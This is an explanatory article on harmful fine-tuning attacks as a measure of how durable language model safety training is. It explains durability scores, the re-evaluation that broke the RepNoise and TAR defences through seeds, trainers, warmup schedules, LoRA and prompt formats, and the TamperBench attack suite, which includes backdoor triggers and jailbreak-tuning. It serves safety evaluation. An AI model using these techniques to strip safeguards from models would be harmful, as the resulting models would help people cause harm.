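# Harmful fine-tuning attacks as a measure of how durable language model safety training is

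## How fine-tuning attacks are turned into a durability score

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a released language model that weakens its safety behaviour, usually on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Anyone who holds a model's weights can do it, and so can some customers of companies that keep their weights private. Researchers also use it as a test. They attack a model with a set of fine-tuning runs, check how it then answers harmful requests, and take the remaining safety as a measure of the model's durability. Many papers call this property tamper resistance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls a safeguard durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or can remove it only with much more difficulty.

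To compute a durability score, a researcher has to decide which attacks to run and for how long, what counts as harm, what counts as a working model, and how to combine a dozen results into one number.

### Refusal training and access to the weights

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives high probability to suitable continuations of a text. A model trained only on web text has no particular tendency to refuse requests for help with a crime. Developers add that tendency with refusal training, which usually takes two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce example refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Both methods alter the same weights that the model's other abilities depend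 on, so anyone who can change those weights can also change the refusals.

How much control an attacker has over fine-tuning depends on how the model is released. When a developer publishes open weights, users can download the model and run it on their own machines, outside the developer's moderation, monitoring and access controls. The attacker then controls every fine-tuning setting, and most durability scores concern this case. A company that keeps its weights private may still sell a fine-tuning API, an online service that trains a private copy of the model on examples the customer uploads and lets the customer query the result. The company can inspect the data and controls the training procedure. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they could set only the number of passes over the data.

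Fine-tuning itself is simple to state. Given prompts $x_i$ and target answers $y_i$, full-parameter fine-tuning looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to all the weights $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid x_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

At each step, the optimiser uses a batch of examples to compute which direction of change in the weights would make the target answers more probable, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move. The procedure is the same whether the target answers are recipes, refusals or instructions for fraud.

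Training every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for each weight it trains. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. As Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, describe it, the method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

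Here the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the released model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA adjusts 131,072, less than one per cent as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the user can add $BA$ into $W_0$ to get an ordinary model with no extra matrices.

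An attack suite, the set of attacks that researchers run against a model, often includes both LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning. LoRA needs fewer computing resources, but it limits the change in each matrix to rank $r$, while full-parameter fine-tuning can move the weights in any direction. A defence that stops one may therefore not stop the other.

### The findings of 2023

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two models on ten harmful examples, for five passes over the data, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of under $0.20, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, after only five gradient steps. With a hundred examples, the Llama model reached 80.0%. Even one pass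 over Alpaca, a common and harmless instruction dataset, raised the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Those attacks targeted a small open model and a model behind an API. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that a much larger model was also vulnerable. Using LoRA on one GPU, for less than $200, they reduced the number of harmful prompts the 70-billion-parameter model refused from 744 of 783 to 5. Its score on a general knowledge test went from 0.62 to 0.63, so the attack caused no measurable loss of ability.

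Newer models are also vulnerable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched for strong attacks on 21 open-weight models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and found at least one highly effective attack on each.

### Why a refusal test misses this

A refusal test gives the finished model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. This measures behaviour only at the model's current weights, whereas durability depends on how behaviour changes as the weights change. Two models can give nearly identical answers before fine-tuning and behave quite differently after the same fifty training steps, and testing the unmodified models with more prompts will not reveal the difference.

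Which of two models appears more durable can depend on a single attack setting, such as the number of passes over the training data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tried an attack with ten examples that contained nothing overtly harmful but trained the model to take on an obedient identity. Before this training, neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor Llama-2-7b-Chat gave any answers that received the top harmfulness grade. After three passes over the examples, 7.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 54.2% of Llama's received that grade. After ten passes, the rates were 87.3% and 68.2%. The models would therefore have tied on a refusal test before the attack, while GPT-3.5 Turbo would have appeared more durable after three passes and Llama after ten. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's service hid most of its training settings and the two models did not undergo the same procedure.

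Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) say in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that developers of open models tend to test only the version they release. The paper's toolkit evaluates each model with its safeguards intact and again with them removed. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between the two versions.

### The score

Most of the notation here follows *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which treats an attack as a function that takes a model's weights and returns altered ones.

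Let $\theta_c$ be the weights of a candidate $c$, a model produced by one safety-training recipe. An attack configuration $a$ specifies the data, learning rate, schedule, batch size, number of steps, and trainable weights for a fine-tuning run. Running this attack on the candidate produces the attacked model $a(\theta_c)$. A judge then gives that model a harmfulness score $H$ between 0 and 1, and a capability test gives it a score $U$.

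The configurations in a suite fall into types, such as LoRA on harmful data or full-parameter training on translated data. Write $S_k$ for the configurations of type $k$. The result for that type is the most harmful model that still works:

$$h_k(c) = \max\{\,H(a(\theta_c)) : a \in S_k,\ U(a(\theta_c)) \ge (1-\delta)\,U(\theta_c)\,\}.$$

The condition after the colon is the utility constraint, and $\delta$ is the loss of capability it tolerates. Hossain and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.10 and try 40 configurations for each pairing of a model with a type of fine-tuning attack. Where a suite has a single configuration of each type, the maximum has only one run to choose from. Over $K$ types, the two usual summaries are

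$$D_{\text{worst}}(c) = \max_k h_k(c), \qquad D_{\text{mean}}(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k(c).$$

Lower is better in both: a durable model is one whose post-attack harmfulness stays low.

The utility constraint is there because a search for harmfulness alone can select a badly damaged model. When Hossain and colleagues removed the constraint, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose accuracy on a capability test had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to every request but give little useful help. The researchers acknowledge that an attack could succeed without meeting the constraint, and they impose it mainly so that a high score reflects a real risk.

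However, the constraint doesn't rule out a defence that ruins the model before anyone attacks it. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. The constraint compares each attacked model with the candidate it came from, so a candidate that starts out broken passes easily. Any report of the durability score therefore has to include the capability of the unattacked candidate, $U(\theta_c)$.

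The suite also has an attack budget, which limits the number of steps, examples and trials. An attacker with no limit could train a new model from scratch, and no safeguard would matter, so a durability score is incomplete without its budget. Tamirisa and colleagues accordingly assume that the attacker has limited computing power, with 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example. The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues compares such limits with the ratings for safes, where a TL-15 mark certifies that a safe holds out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools.

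The score also depends on chance, because a random seed sets the order of the training examples, and a different order can produce a different model from the same configuration. When Qi and colleagues re-tested published defences in 2024, they ran attacks with five seeds each and in places reported the average with the lowest and highest results. A score from a single run per configuration does not show this variation.

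### Judges and benchmarks

In practice $H$ and $U$ come from a handful of standard tests. Five of them matter for the rest of this subject.

StrongREJECT is the usual source of harmfulness scores for free-text answers. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) introduced it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because earlier methods overstated how well attacks worked. A model that stops refusing but gives vague or useless answers has not helped anyone do harm. The benchmark consists of prompts that call for specific harmful information and an automated judge. Using a rubric reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge decides whether the model explicitly refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores the average of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a 4 for convincingness and a 3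 for specificity give 0.625. When in doubt, the judge must choose the higher rating, which raises scores slightly.

StrongREJECT exists in two versions, one that prompts a general language model with the rubric and one that uses a small model trained to reproduce the rubric's scores. The two versions give different scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious attacks, Hossain and colleagues report an average of 0.85 from the rubric version and 0.76 from the small model. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same judge.

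BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, provides another harmfulness score from 0 to 1. A trained classifier grades the attacked model's replies to similar questions. Some of the defences discussed in later sections were first tested on it. A score of 0.4 on BeaverTails is not equivalent to 0.4 on StrongREJECT, although both use the same scale. The choice of test could also affect which model looks better. Across 48 pairings of a model with an attack, Hossain and colleagues found that changes in StrongREJECT scores had rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.54 with changes on two other harmfulness benchmarks.

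WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests a model's knowledge rather than its willingness to answer dangerous requests. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity cover expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. Researchers use it to test defences that try to remove knowledge from a model. An attack on such a defence succeeds if it raises accuracy from about 25%, the level of guessing, back towards that of the original model. Since models seldom refuse these questions, WMDP accuracy is a poor measure of refusal. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply it by the rate of compliance with dangerous requests, reasoning that a model must both have the knowledge and be willing to share it.

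For $U$, the common choices are MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options and more emphasis on reasoning. Hossain and colleagues use a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computing time. At that sample size, a model with 45% accuracy has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, and the constraint allows it to lose 4.5 points, so some runs near the limit will pass or fail by chance. That seems tolerable when many runs fall on each side of the limit, but less so when the most harmful run is right at it.

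### Mean or worst case

Suppose a developer has two candidates and a suite of three attacks, each with one configuration. The numbers here are invented.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused before attack | 98% | 95% |
| Post-attack harmfulness, attack 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Post-attack harmfulness, attack 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Post-attack harmfulness, attack 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
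| Mean | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Worst case | 0.80 | 0.45 |

A scores better on the refusal test and on the mean, but B scores much better in the worst case. The measurements are the same, so the rankings differ only because each summary is based on different assumptions about the attacker.

The mean is the expected score for someone who picks one attack at random and runs it once. This is a reasonable way to model accidental damage, where many ordinary users fine-tune a model for their own purposes and a few of them weaken its refusals, but it is a poor way to model someone who wants the refusals gone. If that person tries two different attacks chosen at random and keeps the more harmful model, A's expected score is 0.58 and B's is 0.43, which reverses the choice based on the mean. The attacks of 2023 cost so little that a determined attacker seems to have little reason to stop at one.

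The mean also depends on which attacks the researcher includes in the suite. If two near-copies of attack 3 join the three originals, A's mean rises to 0.53 while B's rises only to 0.42, though neither model has changed. An unweighted mean treats every attack as equally likely. In the original example, A keeps its lead only if the probability of attack 3 is below about 42%, assuming attacks 1 and 2 are equally likely. A developer with evidence about how people fine-tune its models could choose better weights. Without such evidence, the weight of one third reflects only the number of attacks in the original suite.

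The worst-case score represents an attacker who tries every attack in the suite or already knows which one works best. Adding near-copies of an attack doesn't change the score, but omitting an attack can. Without attack 3, for example, A's worst score would be 0.15 and A would look excellent. The score is also a maximum over noisy runs, so it tends to rise with the number of runs, and candidates need equal numbers of trials for a fair comparison. Qi and colleagues (2024) distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security, and favor the worst case where misuse could cause critical harm. This seems right for that purpose, because such an attacker needs only one working attack.

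Published scores often mix averages and worst cases. Tamirisa and colleagues average over up to 26 attacks. Hossain and colleagues report both the worst case over all attacks and a mean over malicious ones, and they interpret the mean partly as a sign of how much searching an attacker would have to do. But each entry in that mean is already the best of many trials, so the mean implies an odd attacker who tunes the learning rate carefully but chooses the type of attack at random.

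A developer who only wants to report durability can publish every row of the table instead of choosing a rule to summarise it. To select which candidate to ship, the developer has to settle on one rule, preferably before seeing the results. A report has to get the level of durability right, whereas selection depends only on the order of the candidates. B can therefore win even though it is nowhere near safe and its 0.45 is bad news for anyone who hoped the model would keep refusing. The candidate with the lowest score may also owe part of its lead to luck or to a good fit with those particular attacks, so an honest estimate of its durability needs held-out attacks that played no part in training or choosing it.

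## The re-evaluation of two defences under small changes to the attack

In 2024 two research groups released open-weight models whose safeguards, by the groups' own tests, survived fine-tuning attacks. One group used Representation Noising (RepNoise). The other, Tamirisa and colleagues, used TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. That December, Qi and colleagues published new attacks on both models. They stayed mostly within the range of attacks that the developers claimed to resist, changing only the order of the data, the training software, the learning rate schedule, the dataset, and the format of the test questions. These small changes removed most of the reported durability.

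The re-evaluation covers these two defences because both papers specify what the attacker may do and what counts as a failure, which makes their claims easier to refute than vaguer ones.

### RepNoise and its original result

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that refusal training teaches a model to avoid harmful answers without removing its ability to produce them. An attacker then only has to undo the avoidance. They designed RepNoise to damage the ability itself. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers use to predict the next word. RepNoise pushes the representations of harmful answers towards random noise, so that they hold little information that later fine-tuning could use.

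The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The first term, $\ell_{\text{stability}}$, is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, and keeping it low keeps the model useful. The noise term measures how far each layer's representations of harmful answers are from Gaussian noise. The last term, the prediction loss on harmful answers, has a minus sign, so training makes those answers less probable. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the terms.

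Rosati and colleagues argue that the defence has to reach deep into the network. When they froze about the first ten layers during RepNoise training, harmfulness after one of their weaker attacks was 0.73, compared with 0.08 when they trained every layer.

The main test of RepNoise used Llama-2-7b-Chat and six attacks, which fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails at each of three learning rates. After these attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 for harmfulness on the BeaverTails classifier, while the RepNoise model scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Before any attack, the RepNoise model's MMLU accuracy was 0.45, compared with 0.46 for the original model, so the defence seemed to have almost no effect on general ability.

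There were already reasons for caution. Each score came from a single run with one random seed. The defence had trained on the same examples the attacker used, although a separate test with different examples for each gave similar scores, from 0.08 to 0.12. In a wider sweep of learning rates, three of the attacks on the RepNoise model produced a harmfulness of 0.00, but the model no longer wrote fluent text. A utility constraint would have excluded those three runs, because a low harmfulness score from a broken model does not show that the model is safe.

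Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that higher learning rates, more data or a different set of harmful questions could defeat RepNoise. They warned in a footnote that it "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence". The re-evaluation matters because it broke the defence at the learning rates and dataset sizes where they had reported success.

### Five seeds instead of one

The original RepNoise code presented the attacker's examples in a fixed order and always took the model's most probable next token at test time. Every run of the attack therefore gave the same result.

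Qi and colleagues turned on random shuffling, kept the rest of the setup, and ran each attack with five seeds. The published scores fell within the range of their results, and they could reproduce those scores with shuffling off. In the original tests at the two higher learning rates, RepNoise had scored 0.10 to 0.13 for harmfulness and the undefended model 0.72 to 0.74, a roughly sixfold reduction. In the new tests at those rates, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model, so an attacker could remove nearly all of the protection by repeating the attack a few times.

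TAR had the same problem. Tamirisa and colleagues had applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress knowledge useful for biological weapons, and measured the result on the biosecurity questions of WMDP. The original model answers 71.1% of these correctly, while the TAR model starts at about 25%, the level of guessing. Qi and colleagues attacked the TAR model with four fine-tuning configurations from the original paper and two of their own. All six ran for 1,000 steps with a peak learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The "forget" data is text that TAR trains the model to forget, and the "retain" data is text whose content the model should keep.

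| Configuration | Data | Schedule | Batch size | Weights trained | WMDP biosecurity accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | Forget | Constant | 32 | All | Reported as a complete failure; above 60% in the best of five runs |
| Original 2 | Forget | Constant | 64 | All | Reported at about 45%; above 60% in the best of five runs |
| Original 3 | Forget | 30 warmup steps, then constant | 64 | All | Reported as a complete failure; above 60% in the best of five runs |
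| Original 4 | Forget | Constant | 64 | LoRA | Largely recovered, in both papers |
| New 1 | Forget | 100 warmup steps, then cosine decay | 64 | All | Largely recovered, consistently |
| New 2 | Retain | 100 warmup steps, then cosine decay | 64 | All | Largely recovered |

For the first three configurations, the published result again fell within the range of the five new runs. The original experiments had used a single run to represent results that vary widely between runs, but they were not wrong. Tamirisa and colleagues had written their code to shuffle the data, but Qi and colleagues found that a later library call could restore the fixed order or override the chosen seed, so they shuffled the dataset beforehand.

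A single run can be badly misleading, even when done correctly. Suppose an attack breaks a defence one time in three. A researcher who runs it once has a 2/3 chance of reporting that the defence held. An attacker who runs the same attack five times has a $1 - (2/3)^5$ chance, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once.

*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis at MIT, supports the finding about TAR. Zhang attacked TAR with both full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others. She also found that models with TAR resisted tampering better than models with no safeguard, so the defence has an effect, but a developer can't count on it in any given run.

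### A different trainer

Two programs can run the same attack configuration differently. Rosati and colleagues had written their own training loop. Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise attacks with Hugging Face's standard supervised fine-tuning trainer, keeping the model, data and hyperparameters the same. The attacks became more consistent, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. When only the shuffling had been changed, someone could still have argued that RepNoise helped in an average run, but the results with the standard trainer removed that argument.

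One likely cause is an error in the original loss. To train on several examples at once, software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. The original code computed the loss on every token, so part of each update went into predicting the question and the filler instead of the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues computed it on the answers only. According to their appendix, they also sampled the attacked model's answers at random, whereas the original code always took the most probable token. The comparison therefore shows that the implementation matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

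For TAR, too, using the standard trainer generally made attacks more stable and more successful. Anyone who builds a defence and then writes the code to attack it can easily miss a bug in the attack, because the bug makes the defence look successful. A bug in the defence tends to produce a bad result, which its author will investigate.

Qi and colleagues also found a flaw in the original evaluation of RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues had described their post-attack tests as using unseen samples, but 75.3% of the test items also appeared in the data used for the defence and the attack. Qi and colleagues built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a new test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between them or with the defence's training data. They again found no significant difference between the models with and without RepNoise, so the overlap does not explain why the defence failed.

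### Warmup and the first few steps

The third original TAR configuration and the first new one differ only in how the learning rate changes over the run. In the original, the rate rises for 30 steps and then stays constant. In the new one it rises for 100 steps and then falls gradually along a cosine curve:

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, \dfrac{t}{T_w} & t \le T_w, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos \dfrac{\pi (t - T_w)}{T - T_w}\right) & t > T_w, \end{cases}$$

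where $T_w$ is the number of warmup steps and $T$ the total. Both are routine choices in ordinary fine-tuning. Yet the original schedule gave widely varying results and sometimes failed, while the new one restored most of the model's WMDP accuracy every time. Qi and colleagues estimate the computing cost at $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations for either schedule, so the attacker pays nothing extra.

Qi and colleagues found the reason by plotting the training loss. Under the original schedules, the loss on the TAR model jumps in the first few steps because the gradients there are extremely large. They suspect that these gradients cause large, unintended changes to the weights, which wreck the model before it can learn anything. A wrecked model guesses on WMDP and scores about 25%, the same as a model that has kept its safeguard, so accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish them.

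With a 100-step warmup, most of the early spike in the loss disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. At the tenth step, this warmup uses about a tenth of the full learning rate, compared with about a third for a 30-step warmup and all of it for a constant schedule. TAR's protection may therefore come largely from making training unstable near the released weights, which an attacker can get past by taking small steps at first. That is weak protection, because the attacker can see the spike in the training log and a slower start is a standard remedy.

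The same account may explain why the order of the data matters so much. If the first few updates determine whether the model survives, then the examples in the first few batches matter too, and a new seed changes those examples. Qi and colleagues did not test this link directly, but it fits their results, since the configuration that stabilises the early steps is also the one whose outcome depends least on the seed. They offer no comparable explanation of why some orderings break RepNoise and others do not.

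An attacker could also get round TAR by switching to LoRA, with no change to the learning rate, batch size or data. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported this, but it had little effect on their headline figure, which was an average over 28 attacks in the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined. Twenty of these attacks were variations on the same fine-tuning run over the same biology data, and only two of the 28 used LoRA. Suppose the two LoRA attacks restored accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 25%. The mean would be just under 28%, which would look like a near-perfect defence, even though anyone could defeat it with LoRA, the most common method of fine-tuning on limited hardware.

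### Recovery from harmless data

Both groups described their methods as removing information from the model. Qi and colleagues propose a simple test of that description. If a model has truly lost its knowledge of a subject, fine-tuning on data that contains nothing about the subject should not bring it back.

TAR failed this test. The second new configuration trains only on the retain data, which should not reintroduce anything the model had unlearned. But it largely restored accuracy on the biosecurity questions, whether Qi and colleagues used the original code or their own. In some runs, fine-tuning on the biology forget data also restored accuracy on WMDP's chemical and cybersecurity questions. A model is unlikely to learn cybersecurity from biology texts in 1,000 steps, so the knowledge had probably been there throughout and the fine-tuning made it accessible again.

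RepNoise failed in a similar way. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 25 passes over 100 harmless examples. In one version, the examples gave the model a new identity as an obedient agent, as in the 2023 attack. In the other, they were ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected from the Alpaca dataset because training on them tends to weaken safety. Both versions largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions on three benchmarks.

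This result damages RepNoise's main claim less than the result on seeds does, because Rosati and colleagues had already said that the defence does not carry over to attack data unlike the data it was trained on. But the result contradicts their report that RepNoise could mitigate the identity and benign attacks of 2023, and it weakens their explanation of how the defence works.

It also doesn't show that everyday fine-tuning removes RepNoise, since the Alpaca examples were chosen to be unusually harmful to safety. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five ordinary text-generation tasks, it did not become more harmful. For one of the five tasks, a later attack did somewhat better than before, reaching 0.27 rather than 0.08.

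### A different prompt

The last change involves no attack. Evaluators usually run WMDP by giving the model a four-option question and taking the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer. The question is plain text, without the chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. In this test, the first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored 24.0% on biosecurity.

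Adding only the marker that opens a text raised accuracy to 39.8%. Qi and colleagues then wrapped the question in the full chat template. The model now tended to reply in sentences, often without starting with an answer letter, so they had GPT-4o and human labellers extract the answers. Accuracy was above 45% with either method. This recovered more than two fifths of the gap between guessing and the undefended model's score on the standard test, without any fine-tuning. The model therefore still had knowledge of the subject before any attack, contrary to the conclusion that it had lost it.

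Tamirisa and colleagues released a second version of TAR after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. Tamirisa's group had found that the retain data mistakenly included many biology-related texts, so the training had preserved some of what it should have removed. The second version scored between 24.3% and 28.1% under all four combinations of template and opening marker, and its score did not jump when people or GPT-4o extracted the answers. The weakness to prompt format therefore applies only to the first version. The results on seeds, trainers and schedules come from the second, so they matter more for judging TAR.

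A low multiple-choice score can have at least three causes besides missing knowledge. The prompt may not suit the model, the model may be able to explain the answer but no longer answer with a letter, or its outputs may have become incoherent. Qi and colleagues suggest varying the prompt and fine-tuning on unrelated data before claiming that a model has unlearned something. Both checks require far fewer resources than a full attack suite.

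### Side effects

The second TAR model resisted changes of prompt better, but it was worse at ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked them by hand. They measured the fluency of each model's answers by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model, here GPT-2, predicts the text. Higher values usually mean less fluent text. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR version and 16.4 for the second. Perplexity is a crude measure, but the sample answers strongly support this result. The second model answered the microbiology question with a string of unrelated word fragments in several languages.

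The damage extended beyond biology. The figures below are percentages. For each model, Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats and reported the more favourable result.

| Test | Undefended | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
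| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The score on MMLU, the usual test of a model's capability, fell by about a sixth, but this understates the damage. MMLU, like WMDP, only requires the model to prefer one letter out of four. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, the second version lost more than nine tenths of its score because its output was often nonsense. Multiple-choice testing therefore made the defence look better than it was, both by hiding knowledge that the first model still had and by hiding how badly both models wrote.

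The last two rows show that both TAR models answered more harmful requests than the model they came from. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because Tamirisa and colleagues had trained these two models to suppress dangerous knowledge and had not meant to change their refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have weakened the original refusal training, much as harmless fine-tuning can. A developer who chose between the models on WMDP accuracy alone would have shipped one that refuses fewer harmful requests.

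### Claims like those made for safes

Qi and colleagues mainly recommend that developers claim less and say precisely what they are claiming. They cite the TL-15 rating of safes as an example to follow. The rating means only that a safe can resist a limited set of tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is enough.

A comparable claim for RepNoise might be that harmfulness stays below 0.15 in the worst of five seeds after one pass of full-parameter fine-tuning on up to 10,000 BeaverTails examples, using a standard trainer and learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8 \times 10^{-5}$. This claim is narrow and anyone with a suitable GPU could check it, but the re-evaluation showed that it is false. Careful wording makes a claim testable, but the developer still has to run the tests. Qi and colleagues ask for repeated seeds, well-tested attack software and attacks designed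 against the particular defence. The TAR schedule is one such attack, which they found by working out why the defence resisted some configurations. A blind search might have taken much longer.

The list of permitted tools also has to be realistic. A developer could truthfully report strong results for TAR by excluding LoRA and long warmups from the threat model, but both are common tools, and no attacker would respect the exclusion. The comparison with safes is also weak because nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model, whereas a fifteen-minute delay can protect a safe if an alarm brings someone within that time. A burglar also has to open each safe separately, while one person who strips the safeguards from a model can upload the result for everyone else.

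Qi and colleagues concede that a defence that fails in the worst case may still force the attacker to put in more effort. They also accept that protection against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning would be real progress, even if it did nothing against a determined attacker. They measure neither benefit. There is some evidence that TAR makes attacks harder, since certain configurations fail on it and Zhang found more resistance than in unprotected models. The extra effort looks small, however, since an attacker needs only a handful of repeated runs, or one run with a better schedule. The model also loses most of its ability in mathematics when TAR is applied. For RepNoise, the runs with the standard trainer suggest that the attacker may need no extra effort at all.

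Qi and colleagues checked their re-implementations with the developers of both defences and thanked members of both teams for comments. Tamirisa and colleagues asked Qi's team to report results for the second TAR model by default. In their own paper, Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR as robust under the red-teaming "that we consider", which is a narrower claim than robustness to fine-tuning in general. Rosati and colleagues had already called for stronger attacks that emulate the worst case.

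## A benchmark that searches for the strongest attack on each model

Few evaluators can study every model as closely as Qi and colleagues studied TAR. With less work, they can have a program search through attack settings and keep the most damaging ones for each model. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a benchmark and open-source toolkit, to do this. They published the paper in February 2026 and revised it for KDD, a data mining conference, that August. The two versions use different attacks and draw different conclusions about defences, so it matters which version a number comes from.

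### Nine attacks

In the KDD version, eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on 1,350 examples each. The ninth leaves the weights alone.

| Category | Attack | Data | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Benign, full-parameter | Text from books | All weights |
| Accidental | Benign, LoRA | Text from books | LoRA matrices |
| Direct | Harmful, full-parameter | Harmful requests with compliant answers | All weights |
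| Direct | Harmful, LoRA | The same | LoRA matrices |
| Direct | Multilingual | French translations | All weights |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Backdoor | Harmful examples with a fixed trigger phrase | LoRA matrices |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Style modulation | Harmful examples with a note about the expected style | LoRA matrices |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Competing objectives | Harmful examples with an excuse for answering | LoRA matrices |
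| Internal representations | Embedding | No fine-tuning data | Artificial tokens added to the prompt |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. Jailbreak-tuning fine-tunes the model on harmful examples that already contain a jailbreak. The embedding attack is applied when the model is used, adding 20 artificial tokens to the prompt and adjusting their numerical values until the model complies.

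### Forty trials per attack

For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials using Optuna, a hyperparameter search program. Each trial fine-tuned the model with one group of settings, then measured its harmfulness on StrongREJECT and its capability on MMLU-Pro. Optuna used the results of finished trials to choose the next settings. It could vary the learning rate by a factor of 1,000, the length of the run from 16 to 1,024 steps, the schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. After the last trial, the researchers kept the most harmful run that stayed within the 10% limit on lost capability.

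Optuna optimises only for harmfulness, and capability is checked only in the final filter. If a model easily loses capability during fine-tuning, as TAR does, Optuna may run many of its 40 trials near settings that produce harmful but useless models, which the filter then removes. The best remaining attack could be weaker than one from a search that accounted for capability throughout, making the model look more durable than it is. The sweep also leaves out warmup length, which mattered a lot for TAR, although the sweep's lowest learning rates give some of the same benefit.

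The filter measures general ability with one multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues report that when an attack cut MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. This is good evidence that the runs they discard are damaged, but weaker evidence that the runs they keep are intact, because a model could pass on MMLU-Pro and still have lost much of its ability to write code. The results also depend on the threshold. Harmfulness rose further when they raised the allowed loss from 10% to 20%, most sharply for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

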